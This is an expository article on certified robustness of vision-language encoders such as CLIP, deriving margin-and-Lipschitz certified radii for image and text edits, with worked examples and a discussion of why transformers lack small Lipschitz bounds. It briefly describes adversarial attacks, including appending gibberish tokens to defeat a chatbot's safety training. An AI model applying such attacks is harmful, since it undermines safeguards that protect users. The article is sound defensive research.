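# Certified robustness of vision-language encoders to image and text perturbations, and the role of Lipschitz constants

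## Vision-language encoders, input perturbations and what a certificate guarantees

Research on certified robustness looks for proofs that a machine learning model's decision will stay the same when someone alters its input slightly. Each proof gives a distance, called the certified radius, and no alteration smaller than this radius changes the decision. Most of the work concerns models that take a single kind of input, usually images. Vision-language models take both images and text, and an attacker may be able to alter either or both.

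CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a widely used vision-language encoder. Sample code on Hugging Face's documentation page *CLIP* runs the model on one photograph and two captions, "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog". The model gives the first caption a probability of 0.9946 and the second 0.0052, so it answers "cat". An attacker who wanted the answer "dog" could change thousands of colour values in the photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice. If the system accepts text from outside, the attacker could instead alter a caption, for example by replacing one letter to turn "cat" into "cut" or by adding words at the end.

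Attackers can often change only one of these inputs. The operator of a fixed classifier writes the captions, so outsiders supply only the picture. In an image search engine, or a filter that judges a picture together with the message around it, outsiders may supply both. CLIP is old for this field but still heavily used. The page that hosts OpenAI's *Model Card* showed 23.7 million downloads in one month of 2026, although the card lists every deployed use as out of scope.

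### How a dual encoder scores a picture against a caption

CLIP is a dual encoder, with one network for images and a separate one for text. In the version Hugging Face documents, the image network takes 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The text network takes up to 77 tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of 49,408. Each network produces an embedding, a vector of 512 numbers, which the model rescales to length one so that embeddings can differ only in direction. CLIP scores a picture against a caption by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two networks together on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet so that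 matching pairs would have similar embeddings.

This design allows zero-shot classification, which sorts pictures into categories for which nobody has collected training examples. The operator writes one caption per category, typically from a template such as "a photo of a" followed by the label, and the text network turns each caption into a vector. The classifier picks the category whose vector has the highest cosine with the image embedding. This makes it a linear classifier on image embeddings, with the text embeddings as its weights. An attack that alters a picture therefore moves only that picture's embedding, while an attack that alters a caption changes the weights for every picture compared with that caption.

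To produce the probabilities in the cat example, CLIP divides the cosines by a scaling factor it learned in training. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) gives this factor as 0.01, so dividing by it multiplies the cosines by 100. The probabilities of 0.9946 and 0.0052 therefore imply that the two captions' cosines differ by only about 0.05, which shows that a probability above 99% can result from a small difference in direction. CLIP's cosines are also generally low. *Modest-Align* (2025) found that 91.9% of the image-caption pairs in COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, score below 0.35.

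A generative vision-language model ends with a decoder instead of such a comparison. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes three steps: separate encoders turn each input into vectors, a fusion step combines the vectors, and a decoder writes the output. The Qwen 2.5 VL models, summarised in *A failure of Imagination* (2026), follow this plan. A vision encoder produces one vector per patch of the image, a small network adapts these vectors, and the language model takes them into its context like ordinary token embeddings. The developers first train the vision encoder with a CLIP-style objective. This link to CLIP matters for security because, as Jain and colleagues point out, an encoder's weaknesses remain when it is built into another model, and perturbations designed against an ordinary image classifier can also mislead the encoder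 inside a generative model.

Generative models also make an unchanged decision harder to define, because two answers can say the same thing in different words. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) address this by sorting the finished answer into one of a few categories, such as harmful or not, and certifying the category.

### Measuring a change to pixels and a change to words

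Measures of how much an image has changed usually start from the absolute differences between the original and altered colour values. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest of these differences, the ℓ1 norm is their sum, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is ordinary straight-line distance.

These norms can rank the same two changes in opposite order. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) lets image attacks change each colour value by at most 2/255, on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). An attack that changes all 150,528 values by that much has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.008, an ℓ2 norm of about 3 and an ℓ1 norm of about 1,180. An attack that switches a single value from 0 to 1 has a norm of exactly 1 in all three. The single switch is therefore more than a hundred times larger by ℓ∞, but only about a third as large by ℓ2. A radius also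 means little without its scale, because the same change is 255 times larger if colour values run from 0 to 255, and CLIP's preprocessing rescales them again.

Text can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel's brightness can, and researchers measure changes to it in several ways. The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, counts the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another, so "cat" and "cart" are one edit apart. Other work counts changed tokens. The two counts can differ because a single typo may cause the model to split a word into different tokens. A third approach keeps the original text intact and limits how many tokens an attacker can append, as in attacks that add a string of gibberish to a request to defeat a chatbot's safety training.

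One can also measure a text perturbation as a shift in the word embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input of the text network. The ℓ2 norm and the mathematics used for images then apply, but this changes what a certificate guarantees. The vocabulary has only 49,408 vectors, so almost every point near a given word's vector corresponds to no token, and an attacker who can only type cannot reach it.

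A small edit can also change what a text means. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing one character turned a word into a different word and made an image generator draw a different object. They also cite a study in which researchers found that 56.5% of their own token-level attacks changed the meaning of the sentence. One remedy is to forbid edits that create new English words. Abad Rocamora and colleagues apply this rule in their retrieval and image-generation tests but not in zero-shot classification. Results obtained under the rule cover only attacks that follow it.

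None of these text measures converts into a pixel norm. Pixel norms are at least related to each other by fixed inequalities. For an image of CLIP's size, the ℓ2 norm is never smaller than the ℓ∞ norm and never more than about 388 times larger. No such relation exists between an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 and an edit distance of 2. Comparing their sizes requires an added assumption, perhaps that two changes are equally large if they take an attacker the same effort, or if people notice them equally often, and different assumptions will give different conversions.

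Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, measure text and image changes separately. Their perturbation budget (d, ε) allows an attacker to make up to d changes to the text together with an image change of ℓ2 length up to ε. They argue that a single norm covering both inputs fails to capture the worst an attacker can do by changing them at once.

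### Margin, certified radius and certified accuracy

The margin is the winning class's score minus the score of its closest rival. For the cat photograph, it is about 0.05 in cosine similarity. Because the attacker changes the input and the margin measures a difference in outputs, the margin yields a guarantee only when combined with a limit on how fast the scores can change as the input changes.

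A certified radius is a proven lower bound on the distance from an input to the nearest altered version that receives a different decision. If the cat photograph has a certified radius of 0.2 in ℓ2, the model classifies every picture within 0.2 of it as "cat", including those nobody has tested. Beyond 0.2, the decision may change, or it may stay the same at much greater distances.

Researchers summarise results on a test set by certified accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof holds at a given radius or budget. Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 pictures correctly, and the proof holds at radius 0.25 for 600 of those and at radius 0.5 for 300. Its certified accuracy is 60% at radius 0.25 and 30% at radius 0.5. At radius zero, certified accuracy equals ordinary accuracy, here 80%, and it cannot rise as the radius grows.

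### What a certificate does not establish

Most published robustness figures for CLIP are empirical, meaning they report accuracy under the attacks the researchers tried. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained a text encoder that raised accuracy on the news-topic dataset AG-News from 44.5% to 63.3% when an attacker can change one character. Their attack tries only some of the possible edits, so a more thorough search could find failures it missed and lower the figure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, states more generally that a single failed attack is no evidence of robustness.

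Accuracy under the worst possible attack is therefore at least the certified accuracy and at most the empirical accuracy. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, checked this ordering on their own image classifiers and found that empirical accuracy was higher than certified accuracy at every attack size. Such checks are useful because software can implement a correct theorem incorrectly. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certifiable networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe a certifier that reported a model as robust on 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits, although attacks found adversarial examples within the certified radius.

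Even a sound certificate covers only a specified set of changes. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees barely affects what a person recognises in it but changes many of its colour values. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that guarantees in ℓp norms (such as ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞) are unlikely to cover such a rotation.

A certificate also guarantees only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Suppose an attacker has already altered the cat photograph and the model now answers "dog". The altered picture may still receive a positive certified radius, which is then a lower bound on how much the picture must change before the model answers "cat" again. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the existence of a certificate does not indicate whether someone has tampered with the input. Their extreme example is a classifier that returns the same class with the same confidence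 for every input, so that every input receives a certificate even though the classifier is useless. Certified accuracy guards against this in testing, where the true labels are available. They are not available in operation, and Brau and colleagues know of no method that comes close to certifying correctness there.

Stability to text edits can be undesirable. Changing one letter turns "a photo of a bat" into "a photo of a cat", and a search engine should return different pictures for the two.

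A certificate gives a lower bound on robustness, so a small certified radius may belong to a fragile model or to a robust model with a weak proof. Brau and colleagues treat robustness and certifiability as logically independent. A model may be hard to fool even when there is no way to prove it, while a simple linear classifier with small margins has exact but tiny certificates.

A certified radius can be smaller than the true distance to the nearest violation. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) compared the certified radius with the distance at which an optimisation procedure found a violation, using 82 inputs to models that predict numbers instead of classes. The distance found was on average 3.4 times the certified radius. The true distance lies between the two, so part of the gap may come from an imperfect search and the rest from the proof. *Certified vs. Empirical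 Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) also found empirical accuracy well above certified accuracy for image classifiers, but it measured the attacks in ℓ∞ and the certificates in ℓ2, which makes the size of the gap hard to interpret. Image and text radii usually come from different proofs, so a threefold difference between them could arise without any difference in the encoders.

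### Two routes to a certificate

Computing the exact distance is impractical for large networks. Brau and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete for a common type of network, so the running time of every known exact method can increase very rapidly as the network grows. Two methods that need less computation give lower bounds on the distance instead.

The first is a Lipschitz bound, a proven number L such that any change to the input changes the model's output by at most L times as much. Dividing the margin by L, and by a small constant that depends on the norm, gives a certified radius after a single run of the model.

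The other route, randomized smoothing, replaces the model's answer with its average or majority answer over many copies of the input, each with random noise added. A more one-sided vote gives a larger certified radius. Because the vote comes from a finite sample, the guarantee holds only with a chosen statistical confidence, such as 99.9%.

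## How a margin and a Lipschitz constant give a certified radius

A Lipschitz certificate compares the margin, which is the winning class's lead, with the most that a change to the input could reduce it. The Lipschitz bound L limits that reduction. The operator computes L once, in advance, so certifying each new input takes little computation. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) reports certifying the whole test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, in 0.4 seconds, while randomized smoothing took more than ten hours.

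### The general certificate and its proof

Suppose a model gives every class a score, and call the vector of all the scores F(x). If L is a Lipschitz bound in the ℓ2 norm, an input change of length ε moves F(x) by at most L·ε. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that the predicted class cannot change as long as

ε < margin / (√2 · L).

Let a be the change in the winning class's score and b the change in a rival's score, so that the gap between them shrinks by b − a. For any two numbers, b − a is at most √2 · √(a² + b²). Since a and b are two entries of the change in F(x), √(a² + b²) is at most the length of that change, which is at most L·ε. The gap therefore shrinks by at most √2·L·ε. If this is less than the margin, which is the gap between the winner and its closest rival, no rival's score can reach the winner's.

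The factor √2 covers the worst case, in which the winner falls and the rival rises by the same amount. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, gives the factor for any ℓp norm as 2^(1−1/p), provided the same norm measures inputs and scores. The factor is 1 for ℓ1, √2 for ℓ2 and 2 for ℓ∞. In ℓ∞, each score can move by the full L·ε, so the winner can fall by that much while the rival rises by the same amount. In ℓ1, the scores can move by at most L·ε in total.

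The radius depends only on the ratio of the margin to L. CLIP multiplies its cosines by 100, which makes both the margin and L 100 times larger and leaves the radius unchanged. We therefore can't infer anything about the cat photograph's certified radius from its 99% probability without knowing L. Brau and colleagues note that a network built from standard layers other than attention always has a finite Lipschitz constant, but that its value is unknown after ordinary training.

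Training can also increase a model's certified radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2·c·L to the score of every wrong class during training, so the loss is low only if the right class wins by enough to certify a radius c. They warn against a very large c, because the best model would then give the same answer to every input. Leino and colleagues instead add an extra output that means "no answer". Its score is the highest that any rival class could reach, relative to the winner, after a change of length ε. If this output wins, the model declines to answer, so every answer it gives has a certified radius of at least ε.

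### Changes to the image

The general formula gives a smaller certified radius than necessary for a dual encoder because it allows for the scores of any two classes changing independently. The captions "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" have similar embeddings, so a change to the image tends to raise or lower both scores together. A certificate for a specific pair of captions can take this into account.

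Let u be the image embedding, v_A the embedding of the winning caption and v_B that of a rival, all with length one. The margin over this rival is m = u·(v_A − v_B), the difference between the two captions' cosine similarities to the image. Let L_I be a Lipschitz bound for the image encoder, so that an image change of ℓ2 length ε moves u by at most L_I·ε. The captions stay fixed here, as in the attacks in *Robust CLIP* (2024).

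If an attacker's change moves u to u′, the margin changes by (u′ − u)·(v_A − v_B). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. The margin therefore falls by at most L_I·ε·‖v_A − v_B‖, where ‖v_A − v_B‖ is the distance between the two caption embeddings. The decision cannot switch to this rival while

ε < m / (L_I · ‖v_A − v_B‖).

*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same inequality to every image embedding within a given distance of a known one. The formula is also a special case of a second result by Tsuzuku and colleagues, which covers any classifier that ends in a linear layer, including a dual encoder with fixed captions.

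The operator can compute the distance between two caption embeddings from their cosine similarity, as √(2 − 2·v_A·v_B). It is 0 for identical embeddings and 2 for opposite ones. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) proves that the prediction holds if the image embedding moves by no more than m/2, a simpler condition that doesn't depend on this distance. It matches the pairwise formula when the two caption embeddings are opposite and is stricter otherwise.

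With more than two captions, the operator computes a radius for each rival and keeps the smallest. The rival with the second-highest score may not set the radius, because a lower-scoring caption can be much further from the winner in embedding space, so the gap between their scores can shrink faster as the input changes.

### Changes to the text, alone or together with the image

For text, edit distance can replace the ℓ2 norm. Luo points out that it satisfies the usual requirements for a distance, including the triangle inequality, so a Lipschitz constant is well defined for a text encoder too. Let L_T be a bound on how far a single edit can move any text's embedding. A sequence of d edits then moves the embedding by at most L_T·d. An embedding of length one can move by at most 2, so L_T = 2 is valid for every such encoder, but it is far too large to certify anything.

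Suppose an attacker may make up to d edits in each of the two captions while the picture stays the same. The image embedding has length one, so moving a caption's embedding by L_T·d changes its cosine with the image by at most L_T·d. The winner can lose this amount and the rival can gain it. The decision is safe while

d < m / (2 · L_T).

The factor of 2 applies when the attacker can make up to d edits to each of the two captions. If only one caption can change, or if both captions share a total of d edits, the limit is m / L_T. The step from caption embeddings to scores does not depend on how the text encoder works. *How Much Data Is Enough?* (Thompson, 2025) uses the same property of CLIP-style scores to estimate how many examples a developer needs to measure a model's accuracy and calibration reliably.

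An image search reverses the roles, comparing one text query with many pictures. By the same argument as for images, picture A stays ahead of picture B while L_T·d·‖u_A − u_B‖ is below the margin between them. The text radius therefore depends on how similar the two pictures' embeddings are, and the bound has no factor of 2.

An attacker who controls both inputs can combine the two kinds of change. To bound the damage, change the picture first and leave the captions alone, which costs at most L_I·ε·‖v_A − v_B‖ of the margin. Then edit the captions with the altered picture in place. Its embedding still has length one, so this costs at most another 2·L_T·d. The decision is safe under the perturbation budget (d, ε) if

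L_I·ε·‖v_A − v_B‖ + 2·L_T·d < m.

Image and text changes draw on the same margin, so every permitted edit leaves less room for changes to the pixels.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A photograph has a cosine of 0.28 with the "cat" caption and 0.22 with the "dog" caption, so m = 0.06. The two captions have a cosine of 0.7, so their embeddings are √0.6 ≈ 0.775 apart. L_I is 0.1, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

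The image radius is 0.06 / (0.1 × 0.775), or about 0.77. Within this radius, an attacker can change a single colour value by about three quarters of its full range, or change all 150,528 values in a CLIP-sized image by about half a step each on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

Other valid formulas give smaller radii for the same encoder and picture. The m/2 condition gives 0.3, and the general formula with √2 gives about 0.33 for these two captions. If there were 1,000 captions, each with a cosine of 0.7 to every other, the general formula would give only about 0.016, because a bound on the whole score vector grows with the number of similar captions. The pairwise formula would still give 0.77, almost 50 times as large, if no other rival came closer than "dog".

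If we add a third caption with a cosine of 0.20 to the photograph and 0.1 to the "cat" caption, "cat" leads it by 0.08, which is more than its lead over "dog". But the third caption's embedding is about 1.34 away from that of "cat", which gives a radius of 0.60. This is smaller than the radius for "dog", so the third caption sets the image radius. For text changes, "dog" still sets the radius, because that formula does not include the distance between captions.

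In the earlier example with two captions, the attacker may also be able to edit both. If L_T is 0.05 per edit, the text radius is then 0.06 / (2 × 0.05) = 0.6 edits per caption. Edits are whole numbers, so the certificate covers none. If L_T is 0.02, the radius is 1.5, and the certificate covers one edit in each caption.

The certified text radius is a whole number of edits, so a smaller L_T does not always increase it. In this example, any L_T from 0.015 up to just under 0.03 certifies exactly one edit per caption, so lowering the bound from 0.029 to 0.016 leaves the radius unchanged. Any L_T of 0.03 or more certifies none, whether it is just over the threshold or 50 times larger. The image radius, by contrast, grows with any reduction in L_I. The text certificate also depends on whether the attacker can edit both captions or only one. If the attacker has a single edit to use on either caption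 and L_T = 0.05, the margin of 0.06 falls by at most 0.05, so the edit is certified.

With L_T = 0.02, one edit in each caption uses up 0.04 of the margin. The remaining 0.02 supports an image radius of about 0.26, a third of the radius without edits. An image change of length 0.7 is safe on its own, and so is one edit per caption, but the joint condition does not cover the two together. Certifying each input separately therefore does not guarantee robustness when both change.

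### What an upper bound leaves open

A Lipschitz bound limits how much an encoder can amplify a change, but the encoder may amplify every change by less than the bound.

Leino and colleagues compared two networks for classifying handwritten digits that had similar accuracy under attack but very different certified accuracy. The first, trained in the ordinary way, classified 99.2% of the test set correctly. Its accuracy was still 96.9% under PGD, an attack that improves its changes to the pixels over many small steps, when the attacker could change each image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.3. The Lipschitz certificate at that distance covered 0.0% of the images. The second network, trained for certification, had an accuracy of 97.8% under the same attack and a certified accuracy of 95.7%.

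Tsuzuku and colleagues tried to find out where such a gap comes from. For an ordinary image classifier, their median certified radius was 0.012, while the median attack they found had a length of 0.97, about 80 times as much. They split the gap into three parts:

- The bound they could prove was about 39.9 times their estimate of the true Lipschitz constant.
- The constant for all inputs was about 1.13 times the local Lipschitz constant, which covers only inputs near the one being certified.
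- The attacks they found were about 1.82 times as long as the radius that the local constant would give.

These ratios are approximate because the researchers estimated the true constants from the steepest slopes they found. Still, most of the gap came from the proof rather than the model's behaviour. Training with their method lowered the three ratios to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15 and raised the median certified radius to 1.02.

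The last ratio would remain even if the local constant were known exactly. The certificate assumes that the scores change at the steepest possible rate, in the most harmful direction, all the way to the decision boundary, and real models rarely behave that way. In a dual encoder, an image change may also move the embedding far in a direction perpendicular to v_A − v_B, which does not change the margin over B.

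A local constant can still help because it is never larger than the global one, but the resulting radius cannot extend beyond the neighbourhood where that constant holds. Leino and colleagues point out that a local bound also takes more computation because it must be recomputed for every input. They proved that if local constants certify a set of inputs for one model, another model exists that gives the same answers on those inputs and certifies them with a single global constant, though training may not find it. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the global bound was more than ten million after ordinary training and 15.8 after certificate-based training.

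Proving that amplification does happen requires an actual pair of inputs. If one edit moves a caption's embedding by 0.3, the true constant is at least 0.3 per edit. A proven upper bound of 0.3 only rules out larger values. Proven upper bounds for the image and text encoders therefore do not show which encoder is more sensitive, which limits how far they can support the claim that images must have smaller radii than text. Whether anyone can prove values as low as those in the example for a real transformer encoder is a separate question.

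### Classifiers that add up evidence from two inputs

Some multimodal models combine their inputs differently from CLIP. *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference* (Yang et al., ICLR 2024) studies classifiers with a separate encoder for each modality, such as audio and video. These classifiers concatenate the two embeddings and apply a linear layer to get class scores, so each score is the sum of an audio term, a video term and a constant.

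The winner's lead over a rival is a sum of the same kind. Yang and colleagues write each modality's part of the lead as a weight c times a representation margin. The weight measures how strongly the final layer uses that modality to tell the two classes apart, and the margin measures how clearly the modality's embedding favours the winner. If the margin has Lipschitz constant τ, changing that modality's input by a distance ε reduces the lead by at most c·τ·ε.

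The product c·τ therefore indicates how vulnerable each modality is. If an attacker changes only the audio or only the video, the certified radius is the total lead divided by that modality's c·τ, so the modality with the larger product has the smaller radius. For changes to both, Yang and colleagues treat the audio and video as one long vector with a single ℓ2 norm. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives a radius equal to the total lead divided by √((c_a·τ_a)² + (c_v·τ_v)²), with a for audio and v for video.

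As another invented example, suppose the lead is 0.6, the audio's indicator is 3 and the video's is 1. The radius is 0.2 for audio alone, 0.6 for video alone and about 0.19 for both together. Clear evidence from the video adds to the shared lead, which increases both single-input radii by the same factor, so the audio radius remains a third of the video radius because of the audio's greater sensitivity.

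In the dual-encoder formulas, the image radius and the text radius for a given rival both have m as their numerator. But text edits and pixel distances have no common unit, so the ratio of the two radii has no direct meaning, and no single ℓ2 norm can cover both inputs.

### Attacks on sound and video

Yang and colleagues connected their indicator to modality preference, the tendency of a jointly trained model to rely more on one input than on the other. They argued that this preference makes attacks on the favoured input especially effective. To test this, they trained models with ResNet-18 encoders, which are small convolutional networks, on Kinetics-Sounds, a dataset of video clips with sound. They attacked one input at a time with perturbations of ℓ2 norm at most 1.0, and in other tests removed one input.

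They also tested their own two-step training procedure, CRMT. The first step trains the model while enlarging whichever modality's margin is small. The second freezes the encoders and adjusts only the modality weights to increase the certified radius. The table gives accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds, with PGD as the attack.

| Training method | No attack | Attack on video | Attack on audio | Video missing | Audio missing |
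|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 64.3% | 61.6% | 11.0% | 48.0% | 23.0% |
| Adversarial training | 65.6% | 63.2% | 36.9% | 48.2% | 26.2% |
| CRMT | 75.8% | 68.2% | 32.7% | 56.0% | 59.1% |
| CRMT with adversarial training | 76.2% | 69.8% | 46.4% | 54.7% | 62.6% |

The model with ordinary training relied mainly on sound, since it lost far more accuracy without audio than without video. The attack on audio cut accuracy from 64.3% to 11.0%, while the attack on video cut it by less than three points. Both results fit Yang and colleagues' explanation.

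The results for CRMT fit this explanation less well. After this training, the model did slightly better without audio than without video, so by that measure it no longer depended more on audio. Yet the attack on audio still reduced accuracy to 32.7%, against 68.2% for the attack on video. Reliance on an input therefore explains only part of the vulnerability. The indicator c·τ allows for this, because a modality with a modest weight can still have a sensitive encoder. The choice of units may also contribute, since an ℓ2 change of 1.0 may not disturb a soundtrack as much as it disturbs a set of video frames, or the reverse.

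These figures are all accuracies under attack, not certified accuracies. They show that training guided by a certificate can help against the attacks Yang and colleagues tried, but they don't show how large the certified radii were.

The benefit also varied between datasets. When PGD could change both inputs within a joint budget of 0.5, CRMT raised accuracy from 26.8% to 46.8% on Kinetics-Sounds and from 5.6% to 12.4% on VGGSound, another dataset of clips with sound. On UCF101, where the inputs were video frames and the motion between frames, accuracy barely changed, from 43.1% to 43.3%. Adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked inputs, did better than CRMT alone on all three datasets, reaching 50.7% on Kinetics-Sounds, 40.9% on VGGSound and 59.8% on UCF101. Combining it with CRMT added nearly ten points on Kinetics-Sounds but less than one on each of the others.

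Yang and colleagues also tried a transformer that mixes audio and video inside the network. Their theorem requires the lead to split into an audio part and a video part, but in this transformer both inputs influence every token and the lead doesn't split, so they used only the first step of CRMT. On VGGSound, accuracy rose from 22.8% to 23.7% under the attack on audio and fell from 43.1% to 42.8% under the attack on video. Generative vision-language models also mix their inputs inside a transformer, so the c·τ formula does not apply to them as it stands.

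## How small a Lipschitz bound can be proved for a transformer encoder

The cat-and-dog example in the previous section assumed a Lipschitz bound of 0.1 for the image encoder. With the same margin and captions, a bound above about 20 is too large to certify even a one-step change in one colour value on the scale from 0 to 255. An image radius of 0.25 needs a bound of at most 0.31. CLIP's text network and its most widely used image networks are transformers, so a useful certificate for CLIP would need a bound this small for a transformer. Several standard parts of a transformer make that difficult.

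### Four quantities called the Lipschitz constant

Researchers use "Lipschitz constant" to mean the true global constant, a proven upper bound on it, a local constant, or an estimate. An estimate is the steepest slope found at a sample of inputs, either from gradients or by comparing the outputs for two nearby inputs.

Nair (2025) explains in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that the global Lipschitz constant is the supremum of the local ones. An estimate from sampled inputs can miss the steepest regions, so it may fall below the true constant but never exceeds it. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Fitting Is Not Enough* that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard. In practice, a certificate therefore needs a proven upper bound, either for all inputs or for a neighbourhood.

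An estimate of the Lipschitz constant that is too low can give a radius that is too large. Suppose a score depends on a number x between 0 and 1, and the decision changes when the score reaches 0.1. The score starts at 0 and rises with slope 0.1, except between x = 0.500 and x = 0.501, where the slope is 100. At x = 0.4 the score is 0.04, which is 0.06 below the threshold, and it reaches the threshold at x = 0.5005, a distance of 0.1005. Dividing 0.06 by the true Lipschitz constant, 100, gives a radius of 0.0006, which is valid but much smaller than that distance. An estimate from sampled slopes that misses the steep interval would be 0.1, which gives a radius of 0.6, about six times the distance at which the decision changes.

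| Quantity | Value | Radius at x = 0.4 | Valid certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from a sample that missed the steep stretch | 0.1 | 0.6 | No |
| True global constant | 100 | 0.0006 | Yes |
| Proven upper bound | 200 | 0.0003 | Yes |
| Local constant between 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |

The local radius stops at 0.1 because the local constant does not cover x above 0.5. That is almost the full distance, whereas the global constant gives a radius 167 times too short and the estimate gives one six times too long. Sampling the slope at 1,000 random points would miss the steep stretch 37% of the time, even though this example has only one input variable, compared with 150,528 in a CLIP-sized image.

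Xu and colleagues found a real case of this in LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model from Meta. They measured how steeply the model's prediction loss changes with the input vector of each token. The slope was below 0.02 for nearly all tokens, but a very few had much larger slopes and caused spikes in the estimate. A sample without those tokens would have made the model look smoother than it is.

The same caution applies to constants measured on CLIP-based systems. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* describes a defence that adjusts the caption embeddings using the image embedding, then recomputes the image embedding using the captions. On held-out inputs, the measured Lipschitz constant was about 1.4 for the first step, 1.0 for the second, and 0.0001 for the two combined. The paper's proof that the loop converges assumes the combined constant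 is below 1 everywhere the loop can go. Measurements at some points support that assumption but don't prove it. Neither step's constant bounds the effect of changing a pixel.

Software can also produce an estimate where a bound was intended. Many programs calculate how much a layer can stretch its input using the power method, which approaches the true value from below. Brau and colleagues warn that stopping it early gives a value that is too small, and hence a certified radius that is too large. They recommend Gram iteration, which approaches the true value from above and so gives a valid bound whenever it stops.

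### Multiplying the layers

The simplest proof of an upper bound treats a network as a chain of layers. If one layer can stretch a change by at most a factor of 3 and the next by at most a factor of 2, the two together can stretch it by at most a factor of 6. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove this rule in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. They also prove that when a network adds the outputs of two functions, their upper bounds add.

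The ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix is the matrix's spectral norm, or largest singular value. This is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. Common activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, have a constant of 1. Multiplying the constants of all the layers and activations gives an upper bound on the constant of the whole network.

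The product of the layers' spectral norms is often far larger than the true Lipschitz constant, because the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer shrinks. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4, but the two layers together leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. With ten such pairs, the product is about a million and the true constant is still 1.

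Residual connections, which add a block's output to its input, also raise the bound. Even if each block has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2. A 12-layer transformer usually has 24 of these connections, so the bound can reach 2^24, or about 17 million.

A weighted average avoids this doubling. In a network with N residual connections, each connection can output (N − 1)/N times its input plus 1/N times the block's output. This sum has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if the block does. However, this requires changing the architecture before training, and CLIP has ordinary residual connections.

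### Why self-attention has no global constant

A transformer represents its input as a sequence of vectors called tokens. In an image transformer, each token starts as a patch of pixels. A self-attention layer multiplies the tokens by learned matrices, then takes the dot product of each token with every token. For each token, the softmax function turns these dot products into positive weights that add up to one, and the layer outputs a weighted average of the tokens.

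A layer with three one-dimensional tokens, q, R and −R, and all learned weights equal to 1 is enough to show the difficulty. At q = 0, every score for the first token is zero, so the layer weights the three tokens equally and outputs 0 for the first token. If q rises slightly, the weight on R increases and the weight on −R falls, each at a rate proportional to R. The layer multiplies those weights by tokens of size R, so the output for the first token changes at a rate of (1 + 2R²)/3. This rate is 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100.

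No single L holds for every value of R. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in 2021 that dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) summarise the reason in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, which is that the constant grows without limit as the inputs get larger. This growth comes from multiplying inputs by one another, not from softmax. Nair proved that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1/2 in every ℓp norm, where many earlier papers had assumed 1.

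Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with the squared distance between tokens, which gives a Lipschitz layer, but Brau and colleagues note that its bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. LipsFormer, a 2023 redesign of the transformer, instead rescales the vectors before comparing them, so that only their directions matter. Nair's sharper result for softmax removes a factor of 2 from LipsFormer's attention bound, but the leading term still grows with the square of the number of tokens, which is 38,416 for a common image transformer with 196 tokens.

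### Bounds for inputs of limited size

Real inputs can't grow without limit. Colour values have a fixed range, and CLIP's vocabulary is finite. Meyer and colleagues make the same point about language models, and conclude that restricting the analysis to bounded inputs costs little in practice. They quote a bound by Castin and colleagues (2024) for a layer with one attention head, n tokens and no token longer than r:

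L ≤ √3 · ‖W‖ · √(‖A‖²·r⁴·(4n + 1) + n).

Here W is the matrix the layer applies to the tokens before averaging them, A combines the two matrices it uses to compute the scores, and the bars denote spectral norms. When the token vectors are long, the bound grows with r², as in the three-token example, and with √n. Meyer and colleagues report that no better proof could remove the √n growth for sequences of moderate length.

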